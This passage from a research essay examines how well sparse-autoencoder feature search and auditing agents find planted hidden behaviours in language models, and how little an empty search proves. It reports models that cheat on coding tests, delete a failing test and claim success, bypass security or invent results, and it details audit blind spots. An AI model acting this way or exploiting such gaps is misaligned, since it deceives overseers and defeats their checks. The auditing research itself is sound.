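2. At each token, take the 50 most active features, with labels that already existed.
3. Have a language model remove features that are only about syntax or other low-level patterns.
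4. Have it score how well the remaining features at each token fit a common theme, and drop the tokens that score below 0.4.

If the agent suspected that the model favoured Russia, it could not search for features about Russia. It would see such a feature only if the feature had fired on the general prompts, which is unlikely for a behaviour that appears only in discussions of policy. The result therefore shows that a list of active features, with no way to search for others, was little help to this agent. The audit did not test how often a search would have found the right feature, or whether finding it would have helped.

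Sheshadri and colleagues used a public SAE for the original Llama model, whereas Marks and colleagues, in the four-team game, trained theirs on data that included the planted documents. A public SAE has features for subjects that the original model already represented, such as regulation, but is less likely to have one for something introduced by the planting.

The tool did help with one model, which was sceptical about regulating AI only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE list. The list included features about AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed them up with questions about policy. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large in its favour would occur in under 1 per cent of such comparisons, but the chance of at least one such gap among 56 models would be up to about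 a third. Two of the prompting tools did much better on this model, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs each.

### Why good evidence didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether each tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

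One problem is that agents don't use the tools enough. One prompting method was available in every run of its configuration, but agents never tried it in two thirds of those runs, so even a perfect tool could have helped in only a third. Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents often called even a productive tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. Agents also often used the tools badly, for example by giving the model prompts that led to the answers it would have given anyway. This is why having a second model write the prompts helped so much.

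Another explanation is that noisy output leads agents away from questions that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They found the excessive agreement with users more often than the default agent (41 of 64 runs against 17), but the concern for animals less often (37 against 60). Steering towards honesty hurt more, because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have and the agents investigated those. A concept search with low precision could mislead agents in the same way. For example, a query for "deception" that mostly returns features about fiction might lead an agent to ask about novels.

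The last explanation is that agents can see the evidence without understanding what it means. One model had a planted habit of cheating on impossible programming tasks. It wrote code that gave the right answers to the known test cases and presented this as a full solution. The SAE list included a feature close to this behaviour, for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never gave the model an impossible task. Such a clue is obvious to people who already know the answer, so a judge who only checks whether the output contains relevant evidence will overrate the tool.

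This loss happens at the last of the five stages described at the beginning, where the auditor has to recognise what the search has found. A better ranking can't prevent it, but a clearer label might, and so might a tool that suggests a test for each feature it returns.

### One good hit is enough

In the four-team game, the audit succeeded as soon as someone opened one of the relevant features. The new dictionary had at least two of them, and nobody needed to find out whether there were more. A successful audit is therefore weak evidence about recall over components.

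Suppose a dictionary has 20 features that would each expose the objective, and a search finds each of them with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others. Average recall is 10 per cent, but the chance of finding at least one feature is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Finding one is usually enough to discover the objective, though not to remove it. An audit can also fail despite high recall. In the programming example, the agents would have failed even if the list had contained every relevant feature, because they didn't understand the one they saw.

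Success rates also depend on whether the test penalises wrong guesses. An AuditBench agent could submit nine wrong guesses along with a right one and still get full credit. An agent that put "flatters the user" on every list would be right about all four models with that behaviour, without learning anything about them. Real audits can't ignore wrong guesses, because someone has to investigate each guess.

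Researchers can measure false alarms by including clean models in an audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The design is good, but with so few models the results are consistent with a detection rate as low as 37 per cent and a false-alarm rate as high as 78 per cent (each a one-sided 95 per cent bound). The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide their sabotage.

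A model with a planted behaviour can also have faults that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models continued past the end of their own answers and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the conversations they sampled, almost always with models that had the stricter training against confessions. On average, 11.2 per cent of the examples in that training had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. An agent that reported this fault during an audit would have been right but got no credit, because the fault wasn't on the answer key.

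### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours come from short, concentrated training on one subject, which may leave clearer traces in a model's activations than ordinary training does. A success rate measured on planted behaviours may not hold for behaviours that arise by accident.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that had not been planted in the models, then changed the prompts to see which details had caused them. An agent read the original conversation and estimated how likely a given change was to alter the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to a tool that reads activations, and SAEs were one of the three tools tested. All three had helped in earlier auditing games with planted behaviours, but in this study agents with the tools predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation.

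This may mean that the tools work mainly on planted behaviours, but the task was also different. The agents already knew the behaviour and had to predict what would change it, so they had nothing to search for. Five calls is also very few, given that Team 1's auditor read almost 200 features. The study is better evidence about explaining a known behaviour than about finding an unknown one.

### Putting concept search into an audit

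None of these studies gave auditors a concept search and measured how well it worked on the auditors' own queries. A test could do this with the existing models by giving the agents a search tool that accepts a word, a sentence or a prompt, and records every query and every feature an agent opens. Some of the models would have no planted behaviour, to measure false alarms. Before the audits, people who know the planted behaviour would identify the features that expose it, using the firing and effect tests and without reading labels.

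The record would then show where each failed audit went wrong. Suppose that in 60 of 100 runs, at least one query returned a decisive feature in the top 20. The agent opened that feature in 30 of those runs, and its report named the behaviour in 15. Of the 85 failures, 40 would then be due to the queries and the ranking, 30 to unread results, and 15 to misunderstood features. Better search could help with the first group, but the other two would need changes to the agent or to how the tool presents its results. The test would also give the ranks of decisive features for queries written by auditors who didn't know the answer. The published ranks of 18 and 51 come from prompts that the researchers chose when they already knew it.

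## What a missed-feature rate means for a safety audit

Missed features matter a lot for some audit conclusions and very little for others. If a search turns up a suspicious component, the auditor can investigate it further. Dreyer and colleagues found that an image classifier's neurons for "ox" included some for palm trees, carts and Indian people, so they generated pictures of these things without an ox. When a picture showed only one of the three, the classifier's "ox" score was usually well below its score for real oxen. When all three appeared together, "ox" was among its top five guesses for more than half of the pictures. The researchers could confirm this lead without knowing what the search had missed, and a false lead would only have taken some of their time.

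When a search finds nothing suspicious, the auditor has nothing to check. How much the auditor can conclude about the model then depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if there was one.

### What an empty search rules out

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the concept the auditor is worried about. Let s be the chance that the audit finds the concept if it is present, and f the chance of a false alarm if it is absent. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability that the concept is present is

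p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

An audit finds a concept only if the dictionary, description, search and recognition stages all succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that their chances of success are 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, each given success at the earlier stages. The audit then finds a present concept with probability s = 0.31, the product of the four. If the prior probability that the concept is present is p = 10 per cent and there are no false alarms, an empty search lowers it only to 7.1 per cent.

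| Chances at the four stages | Audit finds a present concept | 10% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 | 31% | 7.1% |
| the same, with perfect search | 39% | 6.3% |
| the same, with perfect search and descriptions | 56% | 4.7% |
| 0.9 at every stage | 66% | 3.7% |
| 0.974 at every stage | 90% | 1.1% |

Even a perfect search algorithm would barely change the conclusion, because the other three stages still lose most of the concepts. An empty search is strong evidence only if all four stages are very good. The measurements described earlier are far below 97 per cent. Templeton and colleagues found features for about 60 per cent of London boroughs, and Parkhamchuk and Payne rejected 38 per cent of the labels they checked.

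False alarms make a clean result even less informative. If the audit also raises an alarm for 20 per cent of models without the concept, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the concept from 10 to only 8.7 per cent. If it raises alarms equally often whether or not the concept is present, a clean result leaves that probability at 10 per cent.

A recall test can replace some of these guesses with measurements. If the judges decided which components were relevant without using the labels, the test counts losses from bad labels as well as from bad ranking. Its result then replaces both the 0.7 for description and the 0.8 for search. Multiplying it by another factor for bad labels would count those losses twice.

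### When low recall is good enough

A concept often has several relevant features, and the auditor may need to find only one. Suppose there are five, and the search has a 20 per cent chance of finding each. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If the search always finds all five or none, the chance is 20 per cent, even though average recall over components is 20 per cent in both cases.

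Real searches probably fall somewhere between these extremes, perhaps closer to the bad one. Suppose the auditor's wording matches the labels' wording for one concept in four. The search has an 80 per cent chance of finding each feature for those concepts and finds none for the others. Average recall is again 20 per cent, but the chance of finding at least one feature is only 25 per cent.

For an auditor looking for leads, the useful figure is the share of test queries for which the search finds at least one relevant feature. This hit rate can be measured directly on a test set whose components have been judged for relevance, without assuming that the search misses features independently of one another. If the search succeeds on 48 of 60 queries, its hit rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 68 to 88 per cent.

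### Why misses come together

Features for the same concept usually go through the same labelling process, so if that process doesn't account for effects on the output, a search can miss all of a behaviour's output features at once. The wording of the query has a similar effect. If the embedding model represents "deception", "lying" and "dishonesty" as near-synonyms, an auditor who searches for each will get nearly the same results, and all three searches may miss a feature labelled "statements made to satisfy a checker".

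The dictionary can cause shared misses that no rewording will fix. Anthropic describes what may be a real example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how it tested the model. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. When researchers examined its activations, the SAE had active features for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of being graded. But an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words, produced descriptions about a grader on roughly 10 per cent of the tokens.

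Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because its output mentioned grading so often, and suspects that the dictionary was too small to include the feature. This is not certain, because the verbalizer can produce false output. But if Anthropic is right, every search of that dictionary would have missed the concept, however good the ranking or labels were.

Repeating an audit with the same dictionary and labels helps less than running independent audits. Three independent audits that each had a 31 per cent chance of finding the concept would together find it 68 per cent of the time. If all three share the dictionary and labels, only the search and recognition stages are repeated. The chance of success is then 0.56 × (1 − 0.44³), or 51 per cent, and further repetitions cannot raise it above 56 per cent. Using a second dictionary or a method that doesn't need labels would help more than a fourth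 round of the same search.

### Easy queries and unexpected concepts

An average hit rate can also hide differences between concepts. Suppose 48 of the 60 test queries are about common concepts and 12 are about rare ones, and the search succeeds on 43 of the common ones and 5 of the rare ones. The average is still 80 per cent, but the hit rate for rare concepts is 42 per cent. With only 12 rare queries, the interval around that figure runs from about 19 to 68 per cent.

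Most test sets probably lean towards easy concepts. Testers need concepts they can define, find in many texts and recognise in a feature, and these properties also make a concept easier for an SAE to learn and for a language model to label.

To find an unexpected concept, an auditor must also think of the right query, and recall tests that supply the queries don't measure how often auditors fail to do so. If the auditor has only an even chance of thinking of it, the 31 per cent in the example drops to 16 per cent, and an empty search lowers the probability from 10 to 8.6 per cent.

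### An audit that starts from the components

An auditor can look for unexpected concepts by checking which of a model's components have no explanation. Dreyer and colleagues designed SemanticLens to support this kind of audit and applied it to a network that classifies close-up photographs of skin as melanoma or not. They examined the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer.

Doctors look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving (change over time). The researchers wrote phrases for each of these signs, such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and more phrases for harmless spots and other skin conditions. They also listed 23 phrases for things that should not affect a diagnosis, such as hairs, plasters, reddened skin and rulers. The method goes as follows:

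1. Score each neuron against every listed concept, as in a SemanticLens search. Here the researchers used each neuron's top 20 images from the test set and a version of CLIP trained on skin images. A score above zero means that the neuron is closer to the concept than to an empty text.
2. Take the highest result among the valid concepts as the neuron's valid score, and the highest among the spurious concepts as its spurious score.
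3. If only the valid score is above zero, treat the neuron as valid. A spurious score above zero is a warning. If neither score is above zero, the neuron is unexpected and a person should look at it.
4. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the network's predictions.

The audit found neurons for several valid signs of melanoma, including the blue-white veil. It also found that the network relied strongly on reddened skin and blue plasters as evidence against melanoma, and slightly on measurement scales as evidence for it. These findings are useful because a red patch or a plaster could make the network miss a cancer.

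The researchers then tried two repairs. They removed 40 neurons they had linked to spurious concepts, and separately retrained the network on pictures with artificial plasters, rulers and redness added at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean pictures. But when the researchers gave the test pictures a red tint, the network without the 40 neurons still lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on pictures without melanoma. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the added artefacts.

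Low recall would explain why removal worked so badly. Other neurons in the layer may also respond to redness without matching the phrase "red skin" closely enough for the search to find them. However, a red tint changes the whole image, so it could also disturb neurons that normally detect borders or pigment. Judging the other 472 neurons would help separate these explanations. At two minutes each, this would take about 16 hours, so it would be practical to measure recall completely instead of estimating it.

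Another weakness is that the sorting rule takes the highest score on a list, so a longer list makes a chance match more likely. If each of 23 independent, unrelated phrases has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above zero for a given neuron, the chance that at least one does is 69 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because several of the phrases are synonyms, but a neuron with an unexpected meaning can still be labelled with a familiar one. That would be a serious loss, since some of the method's most interesting results came from the unexpected group. In the ox classifier, people discovered the neurons for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks by looking at neurons that matched none of the original labels.

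The skin network may also have been easier to audit than an ordinary one, because the researchers trained it with a penalty that encourages sparse activations. In their experiments on other networks, this penalty made neurons more specific and easier to interpret.

### What supports a claim that a concept is missing

Dreyer and colleagues also use SemanticLens to find gaps in a model's knowledge. No neuron in the ox classifier matched the labels for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, so they report that none encodes those breeds and suggest that more training data might help.

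That result has several other possible causes. The embedding model might not distinguish Angus cattle from other black cattle. The classifier might represent the breed through a combination of neurons for black coats, body shape and short fur. The method gives each neuron only the label that fits it best, so it might have given a neuron for Angus cattle the label of a closely related concept.

A better test would use photographs of Angus cattle. The researchers could search with them, since SemanticLens accepts images, and could also train a simple classifier on the network's activations to tell Angus from other breeds. If the classifier worked, the network would have the information and the search would have missed it. If it failed on plenty of clear photographs, the claim that the concept is missing would be much stronger.

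### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the practical tools the company tried for investigating behaviour. The later card for Claude Mythos Preview explains how the company used them. Anthropic started with a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline then used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for each concept, and the researchers added others they had noticed while reading transcripts. They sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 per cent of a calibration set. A language model grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out the uninteresting ones, and people read the most concerning groups.

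This produced some good leads. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the scoring criteria for its work. In another, features for snooping and bypassing security fired as the model found an unauthorised way to run commands. Anthropic presents these as individual case studies and as evidence that the method can be useful, neither of which requires high recall.

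The card gives neither a missed-feature rate for this search nor the share of concerning transcripts that the pipeline caught. The 1 per cent threshold limits how much people have to read, but it doesn't ensure they see most of the problems. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 3 per cent of transcripts, both in the calibration set and during training. One feature then flags about 1 per cent of transcripts, so it catches at most about a third of the cases. Several features together could catch more, if they don't all flag the same transcripts.

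In one place, Anthropic draws a conclusion from inactive features. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that this was an accident.

The strength of that sign depends on how often such features fire when a model does this deliberately. Suppose the auditor first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it was deliberate, and concerning features fire in 5 per cent of accidental cases. If they also fire in 70 per cent of deliberate cases, seeing none fire lowers the chance to 7 per cent. If they fire in only 30 per cent, it lowers the chance to 16 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report this rate, but features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly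 once the answer appeared. This shows that the dictionary could capture the model's awareness that it had the answer, though perhaps not an earlier plan to get it.

Anthropic's overall conclusion about Mythos Preview is also a claim of absence. In its risk report, the company says it does not believe the model has dangerous coherent goals. According to Redwood Research, the supporting argument is that the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Feature search is only a small part of the evidence for this. In the system card, Anthropic says it is moderately confident that the model could not keep secrets well enough to evade detection. It gives three reasons for caution, and missed features are not among them: the tests did not closely match the tasks of interest, they put the secret in the prompt, and the model might have been hiding its abilities.

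By September, Anthropic's white-box review, which examines the model's internals, used a different method that needed no concept list or feature labels. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator reads transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder, which turns a single activation into a written explanation. In one coding session, for example, the explanations indicated that the model was inventing the results of a simulation it had never run.

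The change avoids some of the misses described above but introduces others. The review covered transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the investigator would probably never have seen a problem that left no trace in behaviour. The section also gives no miss rate. Anthropic lists seven possible blind spots for its separate behavioural audit, including very long conversations, work alongside other models, languages other than English and impossible tasks. A similar list would be useful for the white-box review.

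### Search as one method among several

A defender of feature search could reply that nobody relies on it alone. Auditors also question models, run behavioural tests and search training data. In the four-team game run by Marks and colleagues, one team found the hidden objective without using an SAE. If search only has to supply leads for other methods, it seems unfair to demand that it find everything.

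A search tool that produces two useful leads a month is worth having even if it misses 90 per cent of relevant features. Auditors could keep using it without estimating its recall, as long as their report draws no conclusions from searches that find nothing.

The reply is weaker when the report combines several empty results into a claim that the model is safe. Suppose behavioural tests would find 70 per cent of the problems in question. If they find nothing, a 10 per cent probability that the model has such a problem falls to 3.2 per cent. An empty feature search with s = 0.31 then lowers it to 2.2 per cent, if the search misses problems independently of the tests. If the search can find only problems that the tests would also find, the probability stays at 3.2 per cent.

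Tests might find only 10 per cent of problems in a model that behaves well during testing and misbehaves later. If neither the tests nor the feature search finds anything, the probability that the model has a problem is still 6.4 per cent. Raising the feature search's recall from 31 to 90 per cent would lower this to 1.0 per cent. Recall therefore matters most when a model's behaviour cannot be trusted, which is also when auditors have the best reason to look inside it.

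The share of problems caught also depends on which transcripts each method examines. Two independent methods that each catch 70 per cent of problems will together catch 91 per cent if both examine every transcript. If the second examines only what the first has flagged, the total stays at 70 per cent. The September review worked this way, which makes sense for finding out why a model misbehaved but can't show that unflagged transcripts are free of problems.

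It is also hard to show that two methods miss different things. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic compared the activation verbalizer with a probe, a direction in the activations that was meant to detect evaluation awareness. The two methods' results were only weakly correlated. This could mean that each method caught cases the other missed, but Anthropic also found the probe noisy, so many of its flags may have been wrong. The card illustrates unspoken awareness with four examples that both methods flagged. Requiring both methods to agree is a sensible way to avoid false examples, but it increases the share of real cases missed. The researchers would need cases with known answers, such as models with planted behaviours, to find out whether the methods complement each other.

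### What an audit report should state

Outsiders already have trouble checking system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because the results depended on internal testing frameworks. It found similar practices across the industry. To check a feature search, an outsider would need the model's activations, the dictionary and the labels. A developer that cannot release these can still publish enough information for readers to judge what it means when a search finds nothing.

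| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Queries | Every query, including those that returned nothing useful, and whether the people who wrote them had seen the labels |
| Dictionary | Its size, layer and training data, and which version of the model it came from |
| Depth inspected | How many results someone actually read for each query |
| Judging rule | What counted as relevant, what evidence the judges saw and how often they agreed |
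| Recall interval | Recall over components and the hit rate over test queries, with intervals, separately for common and rare concepts |
| Untested stages | Which stages have no measured success rate, and which kinds of concept the search could not have found |

The model version belongs on the list because Anthropic ran its white-box analyses on several early versions of Mythos Preview, which may not have behaved like the final one. Search depth matters because the decisive feature may rank low in the results, as it did in the four-team game. If auditors write only "we searched for deception features", readers can't tell whether they read ten results or a thousand.

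With the invented figures used above, the conclusion of such a report might read:

> We searched the final model's dictionary of 65,000 features with 40 queries and read the first 100 results for each. Two judges who could not see the labels found no feature that met our definition of a hidden objective. In a separate test, the same procedure found at least one relevant feature for 43 of 48 common concepts and 5 of 12 rare ones (42 per cent, interval 19 to 68 per cent). We did not measure whether the dictionary has features for hidden objectives, or whether our judges would recognise one.

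A reader can then fill in the missing numbers. For example, a reader might think that the dictionary covers 80 per cent of such concepts and that judges recognise 70 per cent of the relevant features they see. Using the rate for rare concepts, that reader would lower a 10 per cent probability to 7.8 per cent, with a range of 6.4 to 9.0 per cent from the interval on that rate. If the report had given only the average hit rate of 80 per cent, the same reader would have lowered the probability to 5.8 per cent.
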